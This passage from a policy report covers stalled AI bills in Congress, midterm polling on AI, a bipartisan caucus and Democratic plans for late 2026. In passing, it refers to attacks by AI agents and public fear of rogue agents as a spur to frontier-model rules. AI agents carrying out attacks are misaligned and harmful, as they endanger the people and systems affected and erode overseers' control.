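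Congress had passed no frontier law by late November. In mid-September, Saxena counted 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer, none of which had reached the House floor. The midterm elections improved the prospects for regulation. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though the question doesn't separate fear of rogue agents from anger about electricity bills. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new bipartisan group of House members, wants to reduce the dangers of AI without giving up American leadership, so the race argument has some support even among those who want new rules. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could become law, and described Trump as bristling at anything that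 might hinder the industry. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but they would need a two-thirds majority in each to pass a bill without his signature.

None of this did much for people assessed by ordinary software. The agents' attacks were an argument for duties on frontier models, and nearly all the new proposals are about those models. The EU's law postponing the duties on hiring software entered into force on 27 July, the day before the employees published their letter.
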